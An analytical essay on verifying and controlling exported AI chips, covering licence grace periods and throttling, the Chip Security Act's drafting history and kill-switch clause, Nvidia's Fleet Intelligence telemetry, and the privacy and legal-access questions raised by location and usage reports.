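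Grace periods work well against accidental shutdowns but only delay deliberate ones. A 90-day grace period would give a neocloud time to negotiate or replace some of its chips, but it would also give a smuggler three more months of computing. Thirty-day licences with a week's grace seem more sensible for export control. Chips would keep running through most outages, and a diverted chip would run for at most 37 days on its last licence, unless its holder had stored others.

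Slowing a chip is less drastic than stopping it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated this on a model of Nvidia's A100 in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They mainly wanted to slow AI systems that behave dangerously, but a licence could control the same mechanism. Reducing a resource such as the shared cache to an eighth cut performance by up to 80%, and the circuits needed would take up a negligible part of the chip.

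Ma and colleagues could also choose which work to slow. Delaying access to the cache made a language model generate its answer 80% more slowly but barely affected how fast it read the question. Shrinking the cache instead slowed reading more than generation. The method needs new chips, though, and they have tested it only in simulation.

If chips were slowed by 80%, a smuggler would need five times as many for the same work, but the chips would still have some value. For an honest company that uses its chips to answer customers' queries, a slowdown is clearly better than a shutdown, because each affected chip still does a fifth of its normal work. A slowdown can be worse in a training job whose chips work in step, because one slow chip in a job of 16,000 can hold back all the others, whereas a stopped chip is easy to notice and replace. Operators would therefore need an immediate warning,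 and perhaps the choice between a slow chip and a stopped one.

None of these designs offers a local appeal, in which an operator could ask a court or regulator in its own country to keep its chips running. The closest is FlexHEG's "baseline ruleset", which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Under it, a chip without a licence could still run in a small cluster or do work that the authorities had approved in advance, and nobody could later take this permission away. For example, a hospital might keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute.

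The baseline has to be permanent to protect the owner, so any mistake in setting it could not be corrected later. If it allowed clusters of 64 GPUs, a smuggler could divide 8,000 GPUs into 125 such clusters and run a profitable service that answers queries. If it allowed only very small jobs, it would be of little use to a legitimate cloud company. Security flaws would also be hard to fix, because an owner who benefited from one could refuse the update.

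A real appeal would require someone local with the power to keep the chips running. For example, a court in Malaysia could hold a key that extends licences by 30 days, once a year, for chips registered there. This would protect a Malaysian neocloud from a sudden or mistaken refusal without giving it permanent immunity. A corrupt official could misuse the key to help smugglers, but only for 30 days per chip each year. The larger obstacle is political, because Washington would have to let a foreign court temporarily overrule it.

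## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks on exported AI chips, currently one supplier's policy, a requirement under US law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a reliable way of verifying that these chips have not gone illegally to "destinations of concern", which are mainly countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A failed check could lead to an investigation or a penalty, but the chip would keep running.

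### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, with Bill Foster and six other members from both parties, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to none, according to American Compass, a think tank. In late June, Huizenga offered a further revision (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). By mid-July, senators were expected to add the act to their version of the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

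Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

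The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-export bills in that text, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

As of 9 December, none of this was law. The House could vote that week, but the Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign it (Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026)). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the act will probably become law. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill. Removing the current measures will be harder because they are in the final text and leaders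 in both chambers support them.

### What changed between May 2025 and June 2026

As the act moved through Congress, its timeline grew longer and its requirements more flexible. The table compares the original Senate bill with the two later versions. The details of the committee's text come from a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which quotes the text's main provisions.

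| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern | The same as in March |
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Permitted methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | Several, including inspection and signal timing | Inspection, company certification, signal timing, or another method that Commerce accepts |
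| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Required when a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require them |
| Review of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

If the president signs the defence bill on 20 December 2026 and it keeps the June deadlines, Commerce would have to give Congress a report on possible mechanisms by mid-July 2027 and a proposed rule by mid-September. The first checks would become compulsory in December 2027, whereas the original bill would have required them by mid-June that year. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Rehman blames industry pressure for the delay and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

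The extra time has some value. Under the original bill, Commerce would have had to impose location checks within six months, without first publishing an assessment of which methods work. An unreliable check on hundreds of thousands of chips could produce more false alarms than BIS could handle. But a year is long enough for smugglers to move many chips, given how much the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks.

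The reporting rules changed more than the deadlines did. The 2025 bill required a company with an export licence to tell BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering. A chip's failure to respond might not have met that standard by itself.

The committee's text reversed the burden by requiring a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, once the owner had had reasonable time to repair the fault. A chip that stopped responding would eventually have to be reported, which is the approach several researchers recommend for delay-based checks. The June amendment keeps the same trigger but changes the wording so that the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement. If Commerce leaves that requirement out, a company whose checks found 400 servers missing would have no duty under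 the act to tell anyone.

Like the 2025 bill, the amendment also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It adds designers, distributors and firms that provide physical security to the companies that may have to supply this information. The record could become the central registry that delay-based checks need, and Rehman would make it compulsory.

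Both versions define the chips they cover mainly by export-control classification numbers, the codes that determine which rules apply to a product. The 2025 bill covers advanced chips in class 3A090, computers in class 4A090 and some related products. The June amendment uses a similar list but limits it to products designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches, and exempts every chip in the United States.

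### Assessing security and privacy

The June amendment would require much more consultation before the first checks begin. Within 210 days, Commerce would have to consult experts in cybersecurity, hardware and privacy, assess possible mechanisms and their costs, and recommend a set that is effective, feasible and affordable. When it proposes the rule, it would also have to explain how companies can comply in countries that restrict the export of data. A neocloud in such a country might otherwise have to break either local or US law.

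But the amendment doesn't expressly require Commerce to analyse whether a mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities until the later review of stronger mechanisms, which is due two years after enactment. By then, the first mechanisms could have been running for a year. For those, Commerce need only use experts' feedback to keep them in line with "best practices in security, privacy, and export compliance". Commerce could and should examine their vulnerabilities in the first assessment anyway.

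The 2025 bill had the same gap. Its later review would have required Commerce to study methods for verifying a chip's workload and for modifying the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The June amendment drops both subjects, although Commerce could still study any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

### Four ways to comply

A company could comply with the June amendment without installing anything, because one permitted method is a periodic inspection or inventory at the approved destination. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them, for example with dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

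A better inspection would combine a surprise visit with signatures from the chips. If 10% of the servers in a large data centre were dummies, an inspector who chose 29 at random and requested a signed reply from each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. At 15 minutes per server, this would take about a day. If only 1% were dummies, the inspector would need to test 299 servers, which would take almost two weeks. The inspector would also have to match each chip's identity with the sales records, because an operator might borrow genuine servers from another site.

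Another permitted method is a company's periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment calls this an attestation, although it involves no signature from a chip. The company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This suits a US cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia. The amendment also mentions other entities that Commerce considers reliable, but it describes the control requirement only for companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign neocloud could qualify on its own.

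The amendment also lists "ping-based location verification," which uses secure software or firmware and a trusted landmark server. This is the delay-based check described earlier, and the only named method that works through the chip. Commerce could accept any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that gives "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. It might accept company statements for a US cloud provider in Germany but insist on pings and surprise inspections for a new neocloud near the Chinese border. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, described it as having each exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but the June amendment does not require tagging if inspections are enough.

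### The clause on kill switches

A clause in the June amendment addresses the fear of remote shutdowns. Under it, nothing in the act may be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area, as the 5G CATS design would. The clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and a separate clause covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

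The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the kill-switch clause when it concludes that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause covers only what Congress has directed Commerce to do, whereas an explicit ban would state that the commerce secretary may not require kill switches. The amendment gives Commerce discretion to require stronger mechanisms after the two-year review, and a future secretary could argue that choosing a kill switch would not conflict with the clause because nobody had directed the choice. The amendment also preserves Commerce's existing powers under export-control law. A court might still treat the clause as good evidence that Congress did not want kill switches.

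The clause also does not restrict chipmakers. Nvidia could add a remote off switch for its own reasons, though it has argued strongly against doing so.

News reports have not established whether the kill-switch clause is still in the December defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Busan Ilbo describes a compulsory security mechanism on exported data-centre chips to verify whether they have been diverted. Neither report mentions the clause or a power to disable chips.

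Even if the clause becomes law, Congress could go further later. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would be an enforcing mechanism, much closer to Petrie's operating licences than to anything in the Chip Security Act.

### Is it feasible?

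The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview summarised by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's own staff reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

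Foster co-sponsors the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but his account fits what Nvidia has said and done in public. The Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds.

A check that is feasible to develop may still be unreliable across a million chips. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. Its complaint is fair, but testing prototypes on a few H100s does not show how many false alarms a large fleet would produce.

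Commerce could settle much of this with a trial. For three months, it could time signed replies from, say, 2,000 servers in Malaysia and Singapore, have inspectors confirm where the servers were, and publish the error rates. The 210 days before its first report are long enough for this. If pings performed badly, the June amendment would let Commerce rely on inspections instead, so the objection that tracking may be infeasible is weaker against this version than against the 2025 bill.

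### New vulnerabilities and lost sales

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, fears that location checks would make chips easier to attack. It argues that an intruder could steal the locations of chips in sensitive government and military systems, or use the new mechanism to disable them. Because US companies sell the same chips at home and abroad, a flaw in the anti-smuggling mechanism could also endanger US hospitals and power grids. Older chips might keep the flaw for years.

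The Action Fund replies that signal checks need no backdoor. It says the chip's owner would be able to see the software and would control it, and that the software would use the authenticated channels companies already use to manage their fleets. It also says the software could not read the data or models on the chip or change the chip's performance.

A removable host agent fits that description better than closed firmware does. The Action Fund is therefore right that a location check can be done without a backdoor, but a removable agent is also the easiest version for smugglers to defeat.

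Some of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's objections apply only to the 2025 bill. Its argument about kill switches rests on that bill's study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, which the June amendment drops. The Center also expects new components, higher power use and slower chips, but a ping needs no new hardware and very little computing. The exemption for chips in the United States only partly addresses the concern about domestic systems. If Nvidia found it simpler to release the same firmware everywhere, US chips would carry the new code too. A separate agent that US owners never install would avoid this.

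The center also doubts that location reports would catch adversaries, who can spoof many kinds of report. Even a correct location may not show who owns the chip. A chip in Singapore could belong to a large US cloud company or to a Chinese shell company. Timed signatures deal with much of the spoofing but do not identify a chip's owner.

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, also warned that tracking could make US chip companies less competitive, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. The Action Fund expects the opposite, because the United States could safely sell to more countries if it could verify where chips went. Under the June amendment, Commerce's first report must include any recommendations for more flexible export rules, but the department does not have to relax them.

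If foreign chips became a serious alternative, Commerce could waive the requirements. It would have to consult three other departments, conclude that its existing powers had not solved the problem, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. This test is fairly demanding, so customers' dislike of the checks would probably not be enough to justify a waiver.

Both sides have money at stake. In a February 2026 paper, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, urged Congress to pass the act and predicted that location verification would "likely be the primary monitoring technique" under it. That would create a market for companies like GeoComply, which sells location technology and says it is embedded on more than 200 million devices. Running the landmark servers would be a small contract by Nvidia's standards but an attractive one for a specialist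 supplier.

The paper also overstates the security of the chip's private key, which it calls "unextractable", and does not mention the risk of copied keys.

Chipmakers have much more money at stake, because they earn revenue from a sale even if the buyer later diverts the chips. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier chip bill. The commercial interests on both sides are a good reason for Commerce to have someone independent run the trial, although they do not make either side's technical claims wrong.

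### Chips rented to Chinese companies

Chinese companies can rent chips in permitted countries, which a location check would not detect. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The defence bill would write a similar requirement into law. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Commerce would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips, and Busan Ilbo reports that the requirement would apply above a certain scale.

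Before the rule, investigators with proof that 8,000 GPUs were in Johor would usually have needed to know nothing more, even if a Chinese company was renting all of them. Now the same proof may only show which data centre's customers BIS should examine.

Signal timing is too coarse for that purpose because it cannot tell neighbouring data centres apart, and perhaps only one of them is licensed to serve a large Chinese customer. A signed inventory for each building, confirmed by an inspector, would be more useful. Records of a chip's moves between buildings would also be more useful, because an operator could shift servers to the unlicensed site after an inspection.

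BIS would then have to connect the chips to the customer. Contracts, payments and ownership records are better evidence than a customer's internet address, because they can show that a Singaporean customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. To judge whether the supply is "significant", investigators also need to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. Usage reports could provide this information, but they disclose far more about a business than a chip's location does.

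The Chip Security Act would help with only part of this work. In the June amendment, Commerce's first assessment covers chips that someone has illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. A Blackwell server that never left Johor would pass every check under the act even if its operator broke the remote-access rule.

### Would the act require a fleet-wide update?

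Under the June wording, the act would not require a fleet-wide update. It would apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country. Commerce could check the location of an H100 that a Malaysian neocloud bought in 2024 and still runs, but the act would not require the neocloud to install anything on it.

The chips the Act does cover could also comply without new firmware. Inspections and company statements need no software. For pings, a host agent could use the signing function the chips already have.

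Second-hand chips are the most likely exception. If the Malaysian neocloud sold its H100s to another company in Malaysia, the sale would count as an in-country transfer and the act would apply. Fleet Intelligence does not attest H100s, so if Commerce required pings from them, Nvidia would have to extend its agent or release new firmware. For a small sale, inspecting the buyer's data centre might be cheaper.

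Commerce's rule could still lead to a large update. It could require firmware-based pings for every new chip sent to South-East Asia, and Nvidia might then add the same code to its ordinary releases to avoid maintaining two versions. Owners elsewhere would receive it with their next security fixes. It would be safer to begin with inspections and a removable agent on new exports, and to require firmware only if trials showed that smugglers were defeating the agent. This approach would leave most installed chips outside the system for years. If a million chips were already abroad and exporters added 500,000 a year, the newly covered chips would take two years to make up half of the total, even if no old chips changed hands.

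## What location and usage reports reveal, and to whom

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Nvidia already receives far more detail from servers running Fleet Intelligence, because it designed the service to detect overheating and failing parts. This data also shows how large an operator's clusters are, how busy they are and when a big training run starts.

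### One chip's report

Suppose a neocloud in Johor rents 2,048 B200s to a company in Jakarta that is training a language model. The neocloud runs the Fleet Intelligence agent on the servers with its default settings, which send readings to Nvidia every minute. The readings cover power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors for the GPUs, and processor, memory, disk and network use for the rest of the server (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's *Configuration* guide also names components that monitor the links between GPUs and profile the chip's work in finer detail, though its sample settings switch the profiling off. The agent updates the inventory every hour and sends signed evidence for the integrity check once a day.

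The agent can also read the server's network interfaces, machine ID and system UUID, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. The UUID is a number that usually stays with the motherboard even when someone reinstalls the operating system. The listed measurements don't include the Jakarta company's name, training data or model. The table shows what each party could learn.

| Party | What it can see | Main limit |
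|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | All the readings, the building and the customer's name | Cannot read data that confidential computing protects |
| Jakarta company | Its own work, and the readings if it runs the agent or the neocloud shares them | Sees nothing about the neocloud's other customers |
| Nvidia | The readings, the neocloud's account and site label, the internet (IP) address and the chip's certificate | Usually does not know who rents the chip |
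| BIS | What Nvidia, exporters or operators give it, such as an inventory report | Nvidia has not announced any direct access |
| US court | What it orders Nvidia to produce | Nvidia can produce only what it still holds |
| Intruder | One customer's fleet with a stolen key, or every customer's after breaking into Nvidia's service | Cannot stop a chip through the read-only agent |

If the Jakarta company rents whole servers, it could run the agent itself. The readings would then go to the company's own account, and the neocloud would see them only if the company invited it. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains that a customer can invite its cloud provider to help with faults, and that the provider then sees slightly more hardware detail than an ordinary viewer. Access always covers the customer's entire organisation, so a company that wants help with one broken server apparently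 has to let the provider see its whole fleet.

Attestation could also reveal who rents a chip. Nvidia's terms for confidential computing bar cloud companies from blocking their customers' direct use of its verification service (Nvidia, 2026). A customer that uses the service directly may give Nvidia both its own IP address and the certificate of the GPU it is renting. The agent's reports would not normally link the two.

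An intruder could learn a lot about one customer's fleet by stealing that customer's secret keys, without breaking into Nvidia. Since version 1.6, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, customers can retrieve all their Fleet Intelligence data through a public programming interface. They do this with secret keys. Nvidia's *API Reference* lists four types, three for viewing and one for managing the inventory. With a stolen inventory key, an intruder could probably see which servers run old drivers or firmware, and therefore which would be easiest to attack.

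Careless settings could expose the data even without a stolen key. By default, only an administrator of the server can read the agent's local interface, but the Kubernetes example in Nvidia's *Configuration* guide opens it to the network over unencrypted HTTP. An operator who copied the example and had no firewall could be making the agent's readings public.

### Retention and permitted uses

How long the data lasts depends on which Nvidia service collected it.

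| Record | How long it lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's copy on the server | 24 hours by default | Operator |
| Fleet Intelligence data | 365 days by default | Nvidia's customer |
| IP addresses and GPU certificates from attestation | Until Nvidia no longer needs them | Nvidia |
| Commercial customers' own records of confidential computing use | The subscription and at least three more years | Nvidia's contract |

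Nvidia's *Settings* guide gives the 365-day default. A customer that leaves Fleet Intelligence can stop new reports by unenrolling its machines. The unenroll command only clears the credentials and addresses stored on each machine, so it doesn't delete the history Nvidia already holds.

The terms for attestation are vaguer. Nvidia (2025) offers a free version for research and development, under terms that let Nvidia collect a customer's IP address and certificates that "uniquely identify" each GPU. The terms also mention the chip's identity "key pair", presumably meaning only the public key, because the private key is supposed never to leave the chip. Nvidia may use the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and it promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it for those purposes. The commercial terms are similar but also cover service metadata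 and telemetry from the attestation software. Neither set of terms limits retention to a number of days, and Nvidia could cite "security" to keep a chip's certificate for as long as the chip exists.

Nvidia's general *Cloud Agreement* lets it collect metrics, logs and usage data to "operate and improve" its cloud services. Nvidia (2025) gives other services as examples, but the agreement presumably covers Fleet Intelligence too. Nvidia is already working on one such improvement. According to its launch post, it will gather anonymous fault signals from all its customers and use them to predict failures. Customers benefit because a fault that appeared in 50 fleets last month could be a useful warning for the next one.

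They might be less happy if Nvidia used the readings in its sales. Nvidia supplies competing neoclouds and has invested in some of them. If its sales staff could see that a customer's GPUs were 95% busy, they would know the customer needed more chips and might hold out for a higher price. Using the readings this way is hard to describe as operating or improving Fleet Intelligence, so the clause probably doesn't permit it, but an explicit ban would be better.

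Nvidia could also use the data for enforcement. The agreement allows it to investigate misuse and report activities to law enforcement and regulators. Martin reports that when Nvidia announced the requirement for non-US neoclouds, it also created a team for national security and global intelligence. A year of records from a suspected smuggler would clearly be useful to such a team.

### What the readings give away

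Nvidia can link a chip's reports over time because each chip has a unique certificate. If a chip reports from Johor in March and Singapore in June, Nvidia can infer that someone moved or sold it, even if the server's name has changed. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* can also include the dates when a machine first enrolled and when someone removed it, and the first date is kept if the machine enrols again. An auditor could use these dates to piece together when a machine disappeared, and a competitor could use them to work out how fast the neocloud was growing.

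The dashboard described in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* displays the whole fleet's utilisation and power over time and groups machines by place, which reveals the size of each site. If an operator labels 256 eight-GPU servers with the name of a town, anyone who can see the dashboard learns that the operator has 2,048 GPUs there, even without the data centre's precise location.

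Power and utilisation then show when the chips are working. Suppose all 2,048 of the Jakarta company's GPUs go from idle to nearly full power within the same few minutes, stay there for 21 days and then stop together. This looks like a training run, and anyone with the readings can estimate its size:

*C* = *N* × *t* × *p* × *u*

Here *C* is the total number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of chips, *t* the length of the run in seconds, *p* the chip's peak speed and *u* the share of that speed the program achieves. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a number format common in training. If the program achieves 40% of that, the run used about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A rival would learn roughly how large a model to expect and when to expect it. If all the chips fell idle at the same time for six hours on the ninth day, the rival could also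 guess that the run had crashed.

Recent experiments have also tried to identify the type of work a chip is doing from electrical signals. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clipped a Rogowski probe, which measures current, around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was particularly easy to recognise because the program regularly pauses to update the model's weights, which changes the chip's power draw.

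The researchers then tried four ways to disguise training as inference, as an operator might, and recorded another 680 traces. They tested a classifier on each method after training it on the other three. For three of the four methods, it still caught at least 99% of the disguised training.

These results do not apply directly to Fleet Intelligence. The probe took 10 million readings a second, while the agent sends one power reading a minute, or at most one a second if an operator raises the rate. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, but capturing even that takes at least 40,000 readings a second. Nvidia therefore probably cannot see the pattern of a single training step, but it could see when a long run starts and ends.

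*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is closer to the agent's case because it uses ordinary GPU readings from Nvidia's management software. The researchers trained a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records of 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others. They had disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else. The records average about four minutes, so at the agent's default rate each would contain only about four readings of each kind. The paper also cites a study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference across a large fleet, which suggests that the signal isn't specific to one laboratory.

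Power readings may even reveal which model a customer is using. *Energon* (2025) measured the power use of language models of different sizes and designs on data-centre GPUs. Two-minute recordings of four models built for the study showed clearly different patterns, and popular downloaded models also differed clearly from one another. A data-centre operator might therefore notice if a customer secretly switched its service to a cheaper model.

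The evidence for whole data centres is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its methods only on synthetic measurements, with one large workload running over a background of smaller ones. Real sites also have cooling systems and other customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a single H200 and hid episodes of training inside work declared as inference. It aims to check an operator's statement, which requires less information than identifying unknown work.

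*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* favours an external probe because an operator can forge the chip's own readings. Detailed telemetry is therefore a poor trade-off for export control, since it reveals an honest neocloud's business activity to Nvidia every minute, yet a smuggler can send false readings.

### The Strava heat map

Removing names from location and usage data offers limited protection once somebody pools it. In November 2017 the exercise app Strava published a world map of more than a billion runs, rides and other activities. The map contained no names, and users could exclude their activities. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed military bases in Afghanistan and Syria. Few local people used Strava, so the bright lines in the desert mostly showed where soldiers jogged around their bases. Later that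 year the US Defense Department banned location functions on devices in operational areas.

No single run revealed much, so each soldier might reasonably have thought sharing one was harmless. The base became visible because many people ran the same route in a place with almost no other data. A map of AI chips would have the same problem. If a country has only one cluster of more than 5,000 GPUs, deleting the owner's name from the cluster's records does not hide the owner. Nvidia's anonymous fault signals are much less revealing than a map, but they could also identify a fleet if they included its size, country or unusual hardware. Nvidia does not explain in its launch post how it makes the signals anonymous.

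Supporters of location checks reply that data-centre sites are often public already. This is a good answer for the largest sites. Operators need planning permission and grid connections, many advertise their sites, and Epoch AI has mapped some of the biggest from permits and satellite images. A timing check adds little to that, because the best accuracy that Voltgrid News cites, about 20 miles, only places a chip within a circle more than four times the area of Singapore.

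Even when a data centre's location is public, reports can reveal what happens inside it. A satellite can photograph a cooling plant, but it can't show how many B200s are in the building or which customer just finished a run. Many of the Afghan bases were also already known, but the map was still useful to an attacker because it showed where people moved within and around them. Small clusters in ordinary office buildings, and those belonging to defence ministries or intelligence agencies, may not be publicly known. For these clusters, a jump from half to full utilisation during a crisis could be as sensitive as the address.

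### When data-protection law applies

Most of this information is commercially or militarily sensitive but not personal. Data-protection laws generally protect people, so they do not cover much of it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable living person, but not information about a company as such. The data-protection laws of Malaysia and Singapore also protect individuals.

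An IP address is sometimes personal data. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a changing IP address was personal data for a website operator that had legal means to have the visitor identified. The IP address of an engineer who logs in to Fleet Intelligence from home could therefore be personal data, but the fixed address of a neocloud's proxy server normally identifies only the neocloud.

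The court took a similar approach to device identifiers in a 2023 case about the truck maker Scania. It held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a particular person, such as the vehicle's owner. By the same reasoning, a GPU's certificate might be personal data if the GPU belongs to a self-employed researcher, but almost never if it is one of 8,000 in a company's data centre.

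Nvidia's contracts treat personal data separately from other confidential information. Its *Data Processing Addendum* defines personal data as information about an identifiable person that a customer uploads. Privacy laws, where they apply, protect an administrator's name and email address but not the power readings that reveal a secret training run. An operator has to protect the readings through trade-secret law and its contract with Nvidia. Under the *Cloud Agreement*, Nvidia's duty to keep confidential information secret expires five years after disclosure.

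### How US authorities can obtain the data

US investigators have difficulty getting records that a neocloud keeps in Johor. Export rules apply to the neocloud, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracking chips through foreign companies requires access to those companies' records, which may be impractical without an agreement between governments. Once the neocloud sends the same information to Nvidia, investigators can request it from Nvidia in California instead.

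The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for records. A US court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce records the company controls, even if they are stored abroad. Congress made this explicit for communications and cloud providers in the CLOUD Act, also in 2018, after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. A US court could therefore order Nvidia to produce Fleet Intelligence data stored in Malaysia if Nvidia still controlled it.

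The neocloud might get a chance to object to a compelled disclosure. Under the *Cloud Agreement*, Nvidia first gives the customer written notice, unless Nvidia is restricted from doing so, so that the customer can seek confidential treatment. A secrecy order would remove that chance. Nvidia can also report suspected violations to the authorities without being compelled to.

Other governments' laws can restrict foreign access to data stored in their territory. China forbids organisations from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to try to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when that would break European law.

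BIS can easily get Nvidia's records, which is a large part of the software's appeal to the agency. That access also gives a neocloud that serves Malaysian ministries good reason to send Nvidia as little data as possible.

### Less revealing checks

Enforcing export controls requires far less information than Fleet Intelligence collects. A verifier that checks once a month whether a chip is in a permitted country gets 12 yes-or-no answers a year. If the chip stays where it should, every answer is "yes" and the verifier learns almost nothing new about the chip's owner. An agent that sends 20 measurements a minute produces about 10.5 million values a year for the same chip (20 × 60 × 24 × 365).

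The table lists several ways to reveal less and what each would cost in detection.

| Design | What stays hidden | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Country-level yes or no | The site and the work | Moves between sites in one country |
| Checks on request | Everything between checks | Chips diverted since the last check |
| Independent landmark operator | Raw timings, from Nvidia and BIS | Inconsistencies with Nvidia's sales records and telemetry |
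| Short retention | Old locations and activity | Slow or late investigations |
| Cryptographic proof | The exact place, and possibly which chip replied | Which chips are missing |

Reporting only the country each chip is in would work well against smuggling to China, but it would not be enough to enforce the remote-access rule. Monthly totals of each Chinese customer's use in each building would be enough for that, so BIS does not need to know how busy the customer's chips were at a given hour.

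Under the on-request checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose, BIS could ask about only a sample of chips. If it selected each chip with a 5% chance every month, it would have a 99.4% chance of selecting at least one of 100 diverted chips in the first month. For the 36 chips in the earlier example of a small theft, the chance would be 84%. The dates of the checks should be unpredictable, and an operator who fails one could have to provide more detailed records.

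Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests reveal even less over the network. BIS would pick chips by serial number, and the end user would have to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Returning the chips proves that they are real and nearby, and gives BIS no information about what they were doing. The process requires secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

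The same paper leaves the landmark servers to chipmakers. If an independent operator ran them instead, no single company would hold the timings, sales records and usage data together. The operator could send BIS only a pass or a failure. But Nvidia would lose the chance to notice that a chip with a perfect location record never draws any power. An auditor with temporary access to both the location and usage records could make that comparison, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

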